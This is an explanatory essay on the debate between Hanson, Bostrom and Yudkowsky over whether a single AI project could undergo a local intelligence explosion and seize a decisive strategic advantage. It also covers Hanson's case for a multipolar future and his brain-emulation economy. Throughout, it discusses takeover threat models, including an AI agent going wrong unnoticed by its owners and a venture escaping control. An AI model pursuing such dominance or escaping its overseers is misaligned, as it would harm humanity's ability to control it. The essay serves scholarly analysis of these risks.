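# Distributed innovation and multipolar outcomes as objections to a single dominant AI project

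## What was claimed about a single dominant project, and who disputed it

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that one artificial intelligence (AI) project could improve its system so quickly that it could dominate the world. Robin Hanson has disputed this since 2008. He argues that innovation comes from too many firms and people for one project to outgrow everybody else, and he expects a world with advanced AI to contain many powers. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote on the subject at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, bases his argument on an analysis of possible futures. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, bases his on what self-improving programs could do. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who previously spent nine years in AI research, bases his on how firms compete and economies grow.

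### The terms

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". In the online discussion of Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox proposed the United States just after the Second World War as an example, because it alone had atomic bombs and might have used them on Soviet cities before anyone could respond in kind. Another participant doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, its army and most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace, a researcher who was leading the discussion, thought the example plausible. Her reservation, which is important to the dispute with Hanson, was that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and a small group inside it would have found domination by that route much harder.

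A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An elected world government or an AI system that nobody was able to overrule could be one. A *multipolar outcome* is a situation after advanced AI arrives in which no single agent takes over the world. One example would be a dozen states and companies that run AI systems of similar strength and trade with, bargain with and spy on one another. A "decisive strategic advantage" differs from a singleton because it is a capacity rather than a world order. A project could have the capacity and decline to use it, and a group of equally matched states could create a singleton by treaty.

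*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) describes how Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. If a laboratory's system went from about as able as an ordinary engineer in January to far beyond any human institution by that December, the takeoff would be moderate. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point during a takeoff after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than its developers'. As Brundage (2015) observes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he wanted readers to take moderate and fast ones quite seriously.

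An *emulation*, or *em*, is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain that behaves as that person would and can be copied. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson discussed a television story in which a company sells fans an emulation of a singer to chat with. He found the story unrealistic because everything else in it stays familiar, whereas he thought such copies would change nearly everything.

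### Bostrom's account of a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He first used it for a world order in informal remarks in 2002, which he wrote up in a short paper that a philosophy journal published in 2006. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a top agency that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it, but two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

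Bostrom's concept of a singleton is very broad. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a "transcending upload", his name for a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. He also counts cases with no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who hold them would together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another, so that outsiders gained by joining, and if it was detailed enough to coordinate their actions. A singleton need not be intrusive. A superintelligent machine might maintain certain background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed by the people living under it.

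All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, which is why Bostrom wanted one word for them. He thought that a singleton could stop dangerous arms races. It could also prevent a race to colonise space which, according to a model Hanson published in 1998, would burn up resources that everyone might have shared. Another problem he raised bears directly on AI. A state, an elite group or one individual might obtain a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. Bostrom allowed that the winner might then form a singleton of its own, but he suggested that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. So even in this early paper, a single dominant project appears partly as a danger that a different, earlier singleton might prevent.

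He acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and it may eventually adopt technology or ideas for reform from better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would lack these correctives because it has no neighbours. Trying to create one by force while the opposition is still strong would also carry risks.

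The "singleton hypothesis" is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought this more likely true than not. He first pointed to history, in which human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and argued that extending this trend leads to a singleton. He also expected some technologies to help bring one about, including surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though he noted that cryptography might hinder singletons that depend on strong central control. Support for a singleton might grow gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. One agency might also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), and then use it to stop others from catching up.

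Hanson disputes only the last of these routes. Someone could accept the singleton hypothesis because of the historical trend, expect a world federation in three centuries, and still think a takeover by one AI project very unlikely. Bostrom's judgment that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not" is therefore weak evidence of what he then thought about AI projects in particular. The paper also contains little argument that one agency would keep sole control of a breakthrough long enough to matter.

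### The debate from 2008 to 2016

That argument came in a late-2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own capabilities very quickly, or "go foom". The economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman added guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, a community site.

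In 2013, MIRI collected the posts from the 2008 exchange in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book also contains a transcript of the 2011 event, a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky presented his case about takeoff dynamics at greater length.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a far larger public. In a reply dated 24 July 2014, Hanson complained that Bostrom had hardly mentioned the problem that had divided Hanson from Yudkowsky, and had analysed the consequences of one project's explosive growth with great care without arguing that readers should expect it. Grace then led a weekly online reading group on the book for MIRI. Her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), set the first meeting for 15 September 2014,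 and the group's 29 topics ran into 2015. In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book-length description of an economy of brain emulations. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed in 2017, when they drew different lessons from AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play the board game Go.

### Three claims that people run together

The prediction that one AI project will take over the world combines at least three claims. The first is that AI will greatly speed up progress and economic growth. The second is that most of the gain will go to a single project, leaving everyone else behind. The third is that this project will then rule the world.

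A new technology can speed up growth for thousands of firms at once without much economic concentration. A firm can also pull far ahead economically without gaining control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this second point in the discussion that Grace led. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Another participant disagreed, arguing that a project would not need half of the world's output if it could gain the upper hand over the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. If so, control might require less economic concentration than one would think.

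Whether one project would gain control is also a separate question from what it would do with that control. Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote as if any AI that dominated its competitors would be "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other need not kill people or order them around, and that he used "unfriendly" to describe an AI's values and final behaviour. Hanson reworded his sentence in response.

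Hanson accepts much of the claim about growth. In his 2014 reply he found it plausible that machines would eventually do pretty much all mental tasks better than people, and he granted that smarter machines might greatly and unevenly raise the growth rate of the world economy. On The Jim Rutt Show he compared the disruption that emulations would bring to the Industrial Revolution or the start of farming. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reports him as predicting that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and that the planet's future rulers will probably not be much like us. In 2014 Hanson thought that ordinary software might need centuries to rival human abilities, but his case against a single winner does not depend on that timetable.

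Hanson's objection is to the claim about concentration. He finds it implausible that there would be a *local explosion*, in which one small project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, overtakes everyone else within a short time. In the passage that Brundage quotes, he argues that intelligence consists of many good mental modules and "there's no one place to improve it".

Hanson had isolated the same claim in 2008 with an example that didn't involve AI. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need to be doing something on the scale of the first animal brains or human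 brains. A few days later Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, such as how unequal their resources are, whether each win makes the next one easier, and how much information leaks to rivals. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and remarked that the subject should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and said he focused mostly on this and on how advantages accumulate. Hanson and Yudkowsky thus largely agreed on the relevant factors but disagreed about which would dominate.

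Other critics of Bostrom raised different objections. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes from 2015, thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity and that computers might end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. He was questioning the claim of growth itself, which Hanson's argument does not need to do. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found the case for one project taking over the world too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, since effort on ordinary projects rises all the time without any such result. The commenter did not call the claim false. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

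### Where the two sides part

If the disagreement is mainly about concentration, the most basic evidence concerns where progress comes from. If most progress comes from a few deep insights, a small team could find them and move far ahead, but a small team is unlikely to do this alone if progress is the sum of thousands of modest improvements.

Another factor is how quickly rivals catch up. The *lead* is how much time separates the foremost project from the next one, and *diffusion* is the spread of its know-how to others by sale, publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. A six-month lead might be decisive in a takeoff that lasts a week but matter very little in one that lasts twenty years, so the length of the lead has to be compared with the length of the takeoff.

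The remaining question is whether a leader could *outgrow the world*, reaching more than half of world output by growing faster than everyone else, without conquest. A project that kept an important insight secret for years could still fail to do this if its growth depended on chips, electricity, customers and ideas from the rest of the world.

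## The case that innovation is too widely spread for one project to win

Hanson's fullest reply to Bostrom is "I Still Don't Get Foom", a blog post of July 2014 that Arjun Panickssery reprints on his website in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's writing. Hanson did not set his argument out formally, but it amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
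2. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good modules, which are parts that each do some piece of the mental work.
3. Improving modules is itself a mental task that takes many modules. A system that innovates much better than others across a wide range therefore needs much better versions of thousands of them.
4. The rest of the world is already trying to improve its modules, and innovators usually sell access to their improvements, so others can build on them.
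5. A small project can produce only a small share of so many improvements.

Conclusion: a small project can't improve its modules much faster than the whole world does, so it can't outgrow the world.

The conclusion concerns relative speed, so it is compatible with the very fast overall growth that Hanson accepts.

### Tasks and modules

Writing a good legal letter requires understanding the other side's letter, recalling the relevant law, guessing how the recipient will react and choosing the right words. Each of these abilities may depend on several modules. Hanson thinks that evolution filled the human brain with well-honed modules, while programmers have spent some seventy years slowly building libraries of software modules. He also thinks software is fragile. A module that works in one context often fails in a slightly different one, so a lot of innovation consists of making near-copies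 of old modules for new settings. Programmers try to avoid this through abstraction, writing one general module to serve many settings, but he thinks this is hard.

This is why Hanson expects the number of improvements to be so large. Bostrom had used the race to build nuclear weapons and rockets to judge the likely gaps between AI projects. Hanson inferred from these examples how large a project Bostrom had in mind, and argued that projects of that size could not produce nearly enough innovation.

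One objection is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a single underlying ability and therefore a single thing to improve. Hanson replies that this pattern would appear even if every module varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. If two tasks share eight of their ten modules, someone who does well on one will tend to do well on the other. His reply removes one piece of evidence for a single underlying ability, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

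Hanson parodied the idea of such an ability in "The Betterness Explosion" (2011). Someone discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work habits. He then improves the theory itself, and before long he can start a better business, win elections or conquer the world. Hanson thought people would find this silly because nothing suggests that a useful general theory of betterness exists. He also thought that "intelligence", as people use the word in debates about AI, means little more than mental betterness.

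In the same post, Hanson allowed an exception. If a drug leaves somebody hardly able to think, taking the drug away improves nearly all of their mental abilities at once. Hanson confined the exception to artificial restrictions, but an AI system might also have a general weakness that nobody gave it on purpose, such as a very short memory. Fixing it might improve thousands of modules together. The premises do not rule this out, so Hanson has to rely on experience, and he says that as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. The general constraint he does emphasise is hardware. He believes that good software ideas are often available before computers are cheap enough to run them. Cheaper computers help everyone who buys them, so they don't favour one small project.

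A small project might still hope to win by specialising in innovation itself, perhaps using a new theory of learning. Hanson doubts that anyone can usefully specialise in this. He argues that to become much better at learning in general, the project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

### Feedback and secrecy

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both give great weight to feedback, in which better software makes it easier to write better software. Hanson answers that if this feedback is nearly as strong outside a single project as inside it, the project gains little advantage over the rest of the world.

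A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the project's yearly growth rate, *w* the growth rate of the rest of the world, and *S* the project's size as a fraction of the rest of the world's. With continuous compounding, after *t* years:

S(t) = S(0) × e^((p − w)t)

Only the difference between the two growth rates affects the ratio. If better software adds the same amount *f* to both rates, the difference becomes (p + f) − (w + f), which is still p − w.

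Suppose a project is one-thousandth the size of the rest of the world and both grow 10% a year. The project then finds a new method for improving software. Anyone who has the whole method grows 20 percentage points faster. These figures are only illustrative.

| What happens to the gain | Project's growth | World's growth | Years until the project equals the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it | 30% | 30% | Never |
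| The project keeps a quarter of it private | 30% | 25% | 138 |
| The project keeps all of it private | 30% | 10% | 35 |
| The project keeps all of it private, and further feedback triples both growth rates | 90% | 30% | 12 |

The number of years is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, divided by the difference in growth rates. The project's own growth is the same in the first three rows, and only the part of the gain it keeps private changes the result. To catch up within a year, the project would have to double about ten more times than the world. The local explosion in the scenario Hanson attributes to Bostrom would take only weeks.

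In the last row, feedback multiplies both growth rates and therefore the difference between them, so the project catches up in 12 years instead of 35. The world grows faster too, so it still doubles about five times before the project catches up. Feedback that everyone shares therefore can't create an advantage, but it can make an existing one decisive sooner. This would matter if some defences, such as passing laws, did not speed up with the economy.

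A project can try to increase its private share by keeping its work secret. Hanson grants that secrecy may stop others from building on the project's gains, but points out that it also deprives the project of revenue. If sales would have paid for half of the project's 30% growth, a secretive project would grow at 15% while the world grew at 10%, and it would need 138 years to catch up rather than 35.

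This cost of secrecy may be smaller than Hanson suggests. A firm with a secret programming system could sell ordinary software written with it. The firm could also rely on investors' money for a while, and keep buying everyone else's improvements without selling its own. Hanson's point is stronger against a project that needs large sums early and has nothing to sell except the secret.

### UberTool, Engelbart and the blacksmith

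Hanson first made the argument in the 2008 debate with the example of UberTool, an imaginary company that planned to improve its tools in private and then take over most industries. In the opening posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he describes how tools can help improve one another in a cycle. For example, better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. When such cycles are short and strong, a whole set of tools may improve quickly, in what he calls a storm of mutual improvement. He thinks these storms usually end soon, and he counts no more than three in human history that were large and sustained enough to change the world's economic growth rate substantially.

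The closest real case to an UberTool that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of rapidly improving tools, then led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought that if any UberTool could succeed, Engelbart's should have. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else, and that invention was unusually well suited to improving itself.

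In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson observes that the tools didn't seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubts that a few missing ideas explain this, and thinks that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them.

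Engelbart's experience is one case, and he did not fully follow the UberTool plan, because he demonstrated his tools in public and UberTool would have hidden them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work differed from a self-improving AI in more important ways. He asked Hanson what separated Engelbart from two earlier occasions, neither of them farming or industry, when he believed something really had taken over the world. He himself answered that human brains had won because their gains accumulated and quickly fed into further gains. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

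Hanson accepts that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, but he says farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors. He attributes the change mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people came to share more standards, and he expects this to continue.

In "A History Of Foom" (2013) he went further, arguing that the great accelerations in growth had mostly come from better ways of sharing innovations. Early humans could copy one another's behaviour reliably enough for useful habits to accumulate. Long trade routes later carried domesticated seeds and animals between farmers, who could benefit from an improvement without imitating anyone. The industrial revolution began, in his account, with amateur scientists on farms who tried things out locally and reported the results through journals and meetings.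 If he is right, a project that cuts itself off from everyone else gives up what made earlier growth so fast. But the human case also helps his opponents, because early humans shared their innovations with one another and not with chimpanzees, whom they displaced. A project that ran thousands of copies of an AI might similarly share every innovation among the copies and none with outsiders.

In the 2014 post, Hanson draws an analogy with an imagined person in the year 1000 who does not understand industry but knows that it is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging "an industry" for himself, then waving it around in the town square and ordering everyone to bow down. In fact, industry is spread across thousands of places, needs thousands of people to run it, and took thousands of inventions to create.

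Hanson had made a similar comparison with cities in "Is The City-ularity Near?" (2010). He used an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The land is valuable mostly because people want to be near the other people there. Nobody worries that a genius will discover a mathematical theory of cities, build a far better one, and use the profits to conquer the world, because cities work well when many details are right. Hanson thinks minds are like this too, because their parts depend on one another intricately and nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

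These comparisons make Hanson's premise about modules easier to understand, but they are weak evidence for it. People know from long experience that no single insight will transform cities or industries, but they have much less experience building minds. Hanson himself says that a powerful general theory of intelligence isn't impossible, but he argues that people should want clearer signs of one before they take the danger very seriously.

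### The fifteen reasons in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compressed his case into one paragraph with fifteen numbered reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, reproduced the passage on his website in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) and called Hanson one of the most informed critics of a local explosion.

According to the passage, the small team's AI would have to become better than the entire rest of the world at some combination of innovation and theft (taking other people's resources). The modules argument is mainly about innovation. Hanson can reply that the rest of the world, including its other AIs, is also working to protect itself from theft, but few of the fifteen reasons address theft.

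Three of the reasons are about the design of AI:

- In sixty years of research, high-level architecture has mattered only modestly to how well systems perform.
- New proposals for architectures are increasingly rare.
- Progress in hardware seems to drive progress in algorithms.

Eight are about brains and what people infer from them:

- Brains resemble ecosystems, cities and economies, in which a mass of capable detail matters more than architecture.
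- Human brains seem to differ only modestly from those of other primates.
- At first this difference only let humans innovate faster, and did not make them perform better directly.
- Humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which could have a threshold effect and so need not require much difference in brains.
- Humans are bad at most mental tasks that their ancestors had no use for.
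- Many human "biases" are useful adaptations to a complex social life.
- Many distinct modules seem to contribute to each mental task, which explains why abilities go together.
- Even very smart AI will probably have many biases.

The other four are about the economics of research:

- The world may spend too little on research, but not vastly too little.
- Most economic progress does not come from basic research.
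- Most progress in research does not come from a few geniuses.
- Intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other tasks.

Hanson does not rank his reasons, and his argument depends on only some of them. It depends on some version of the claim that architecture matters less than detail, because otherwise a small team could overtake the world with one good design. His points about sixty years of AI research, brains as masses of detail, and the many modules behind each task all support this claim. The argument also depends on progress coming from many people rather than a few geniuses. It probably depends on the claim about the productivity of intelligence too, because if a slightly smarter AI were vastly better at research, a project that was slightly ahead could turn a small private gain into a large one.

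Hanson's remaining reasons are mostly replies to his opponents' arguments. Some people who expect a local explosion argue that a small change in primate brains gave humans control of the planet, and that a small change in an AI might do the same. Hanson's reasons about primates are meant to weaken this comparison. Those about biases and unfamiliar tasks are meant to counter the idea that human minds are a poor first attempt that a cleverer design could easily surpass. His point about research spending matters because, if the world were neglecting many cheap discoveries, one well-directed team might make them. His point about basic research adds little, since a project that had found one decisive idea would not be held back by how progress usually happens.

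The threshold effect is the item on the list that causes the most trouble for Hanson's argument. He uses it to explain how humans could win without having very different brains. But if a small difference let one species cross a threshold and leave the others behind, a small difference between AI systems might do the same. A year later, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he allowed for this as a second way a local explosion could happen. Instead of finding a series of better architectures, a system might reach a level with a large threshold effect or economy of scale, so that a larger system has abilities far out of proportion to its size. His argument about thousands of separate improvements does not apply to that case. He would need evidence that AI has no such threshold, or that many projects would cross it at about the same time.

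Only three of the fifteen reasons in the passage have citations, those on hardware, brain modules and research funding. Romeo Stevens, commenting on Muehlhauser's page, complained that the underlying studies often support much weaker claims than Hanson's confident phrasing suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The list is therefore better read as a summary of Hanson's views than as fifteen established findings.

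### Allied arguments

The economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson on the blog Econlib (2013) that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in a decentralised way, without a dramatic advantage for whoever was first. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan observed that people with high IQs don't usually get any smarter as adults, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and he argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

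Two comments under Caplan's post reply well to these doubts. The first is that clever people can't easily change how their brains work, but a program with access to its own code might be able to change itself easily. The second is that a process can level off and still end up far above human level. Neither comment addresses the part of Caplan's view that he shares with Hanson, but Caplan gave no separate argument for that part, so his agreement adds little to the case.

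J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology researcher, also predicted that there would be no local explosion, and he proposed a different mechanism for rapid progress. In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's page, he quoted from a forthcoming book in which he restated and extended an argument from his *Beyond AI* (2007). Hall expected AI to start working well enough for people to notice, which would draw money and talent into the field, speed up results and attract still more money. He compared this to aviation. By his account, almost nobody invested in it before 1910, but the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris set off a boom, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international flights. He thought in 2016 that something similar was starting to happen in AI.

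Hall's feedback loop operates across the whole field. It can make progress very fast, but the new investors and engineers can join any project, so nothing in the loop favours the first one. It raises both growth rates. In the same comment, however, Hall called some of Hanson's conclusions very shaky, especially the premise of *The Age of Em* that brain emulation is likely in the coming century and other AI is not.

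In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Developing new AI systems would be one of these services, so nobody would need a single agent that improved itself. Hanson discussed the report that year in "How Lumpy AI Services?", which is also in *Our Future*. He had argued that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, while Drexler argued that tasks need not come in large lumps either.

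Hanson quotes two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who doubted this. Shah expected a single general agent to do better than a collection of services at most tasks once people could build one. Ngo thought that if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them. Hanson compared their view to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that these monopolists would then merge. He says economists who study why firms make some things and buy others have found that smaller firms are usually more efficient, unless the work needs tight coordination or is hard to cover in a contract.

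Shah's and Ngo's objection still points to a possibility that the modules argument leaves open. Thousands of firms might produce the improvements, but one large system might be the best way to use them. That alone would not produce a single winner, because several firms could each build a large system from the same ingredients. But it does mean that widely spread innovation does not guarantee widely spread power.

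The writer Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Naam's reasons, which were that AI could still automate only short stretches of AI research, that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress had not yet accelerated. These are objections to explosive growth itself. They support Hanson indirectly, since a project that needs exponentially more resources will find it hard to stay small or independent, but Hanson could be right about concentration even if Naam is wrong about growth.

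### Hanson's restatements since 2022

In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson responded to people who had urged him to change his mind because of recent progress in AI. He was impressed that systems with fairly simple architectures, huge numbers of parameters and very large datasets did well on such a wide range of tasks. He also conceded that they suggested architecture substantially affected performance, though the effect was not obviously out of line with earlier AI systems. But he kept his view because the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best.

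The breadth of these systems is a problem for his 2014 argument, and he does not discuss it. If a larger model trained on more data improves at many tasks at once, then developers can improve intelligence in something like one place and do not have to produce thousands of modules separately. His conclusion about rivals could still hold, because several large firms can buy data and hardware, which may be why the leading systems were so close together. But in that case the rivals are close because they can afford the same resources, and a small project would fall behind for lack of money.

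A month later, in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) remarked that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger and that he no longer seemed to be part of it. He restated his argument at greater length in "AI Risk, Again" (March 2023), after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. This version starts from economic history and doesn't mention modules. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause and that the transition would take roughly a decade. He says growth has been fairly steady so far because individual innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

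Hanson then lists what would have to happen for one small venture to overtake everyone. It would need to find a single extremely potent innovation and stop others from using it throughout the explosion. Its system would have to become far smarter in almost every important area and manage the enormous problems of coordinating its own parts. To threaten humanity, the system would also have to be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool, and its behaviour would have to go badly wrong without its owners noticing in time. Hanson calls this logically possible but very far from past experience. In a note added a few days later, he said a chatbot of human ability would still not be enough, since the system would need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures.

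Hanson concedes in this post that the rise of humans, farming and industry probably each resulted from a single underlying innovation. He answers that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that in each case large parts of the existing world grew together. The second point fits industry better than the rise of humans, since in 2008 Hanson himself had used humans displacing chimpanzees as an example of a new form of growth replacing an old one.

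Much of the 2023 post concerns control. Hanson regards large organisations as "super-intelligences" compared with individuals, and he thinks competition keeps them tolerably well under control. Their leaders take some benefit for themselves at the expense of owners and customers, and he believes people could tolerate two or four times as much of this from AI. He compares a venture that escapes its owners' control to a country that suffers a coup, and he argues that humanity does fine if each venture is only a small part of the world. The case against a local explosion thus supports his broader advice to wait until people can study real systems before putting much effort into controlling them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone who had long shared Yudkowsky's worries, described the post as ineffective at changing a worried reader's mind.

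Hanson has since written mostly about other things. Of the four posts he published on *Overcoming Bias* between 18 and 30 September 2026, three were about morality and cultural change, and the fourth was called "Don't Other AIs".

His main conclusion has not changed since 2008, but his emphasis has shifted from the number of modules a mind needs to the small size of past innovations. He has also become less definite about the form advanced AI will take. In 2022 he thought the latest progress gave little evidence about whether emulations or other AI would come first.

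One of the observations Hanson relied on in 2022 is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far Anthropic had automated its own research and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in progress there. Smith reports this in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* and warns that METR relied on data that are not public. If the estimate is roughly right, AI is already helping to improve AI on a large scale. But Anthropic also sells access to its Claude models, so rivals and customers can get some of the same help. Hanson's argument depends on how much of the acceleration comes from systems that only Anthropic's staff can use.

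## An economy of brain emulations as a future with many powers

Hanson's most detailed picture of a world with advanced AI that no single project takes over is an economy of brain emulations. He described it in 1994, used it as a test case in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and expanded it into *The Age of Em* in 2016. In this picture, machine minds do nearly all the work and the economy grows far faster than today's, yet many competing owners share the gains.

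### Copying a mind without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explained what it would take to make a brain emulation, which he then called an "upload". Scientists would need a good model of how each kind of small brain unit, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, changes state as other units act on it. They would then have to take apart a particular person's brain and record every unit, its internal state and its connections. Finally, they would need a computer powerful enough to run all the units together. If the unit models were good enough, the emulation would respond to the world much as the original person did, even if it got many details wrong.

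Hanson compared emulating a brain to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding how it works, as long as they know the language it was written in. Similarly, nobody would have to know how the brain plans a journey or understands a joke in order to emulate it. This approach fits Hanson's view that intelligence consists of thousands of well-honed modules. If those modules are very hard to write, copying a brain is attractive because it captures all of them at once.

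Hanson also thought emulations might come first because he estimated that ordinary AI was progressing slowly. In a talk with the same title as his book, *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their fields had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in all, whereas Hanson thought emulation was plausible within roughly one.

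In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had used different standards for AI and brain emulation. For AI, Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, in favour of his own informal conversations, but for emulation he relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists and did not ask neuroscientists. Hanson answered the suggestion that more money would speed up AI by saying that extra research funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it was about government spending on crop research.

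Alexander also pointed out that engineers have usually built new technology before they understood the biology that does the same job. Cars do not have mechanical muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. Hanson can partly answer this with the porting argument, since engineers could copy a brain without being able to explain how it works. But they would still have to understand its cells well enough to model them, and Alexander noted that even this had proved much harder than existing projects expected.

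Events since 2016 have favoured Alexander's view that other kinds of AI would arrive before brain emulations. AI systems that are not brain emulations now help with AI research, while nobody has emulated a human brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest published brain maps cover far less. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Hanson's method also requires knowing how each cell's internal state changes, which a wiring diagram does not show.

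### How a wage falls to the cost of hardware

The economic argument starts from the fact that an emulation is both a worker and a piece of capital. A firm that needs a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people, but with emulations it can find one excellent programmer and pay for a thousand copies, each already trained.

In Hanson's 1994 example, a contract lawyer who has become an upload considers an offer to pay for a copy of her. She may agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. As long as legal fees exceed what a copy needs, she and others like her have reason to make more copies. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall to roughly the lowest amount any capable upload will accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to take part, provided the willing ones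 were too numerous to collude.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work.

Suppose a human lawyer earns $100,000 a year. Running an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year, and keeping one emulated lawyer's training up to date costs $1 million a year. Copies made after the training share its cost. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the small extra payment.

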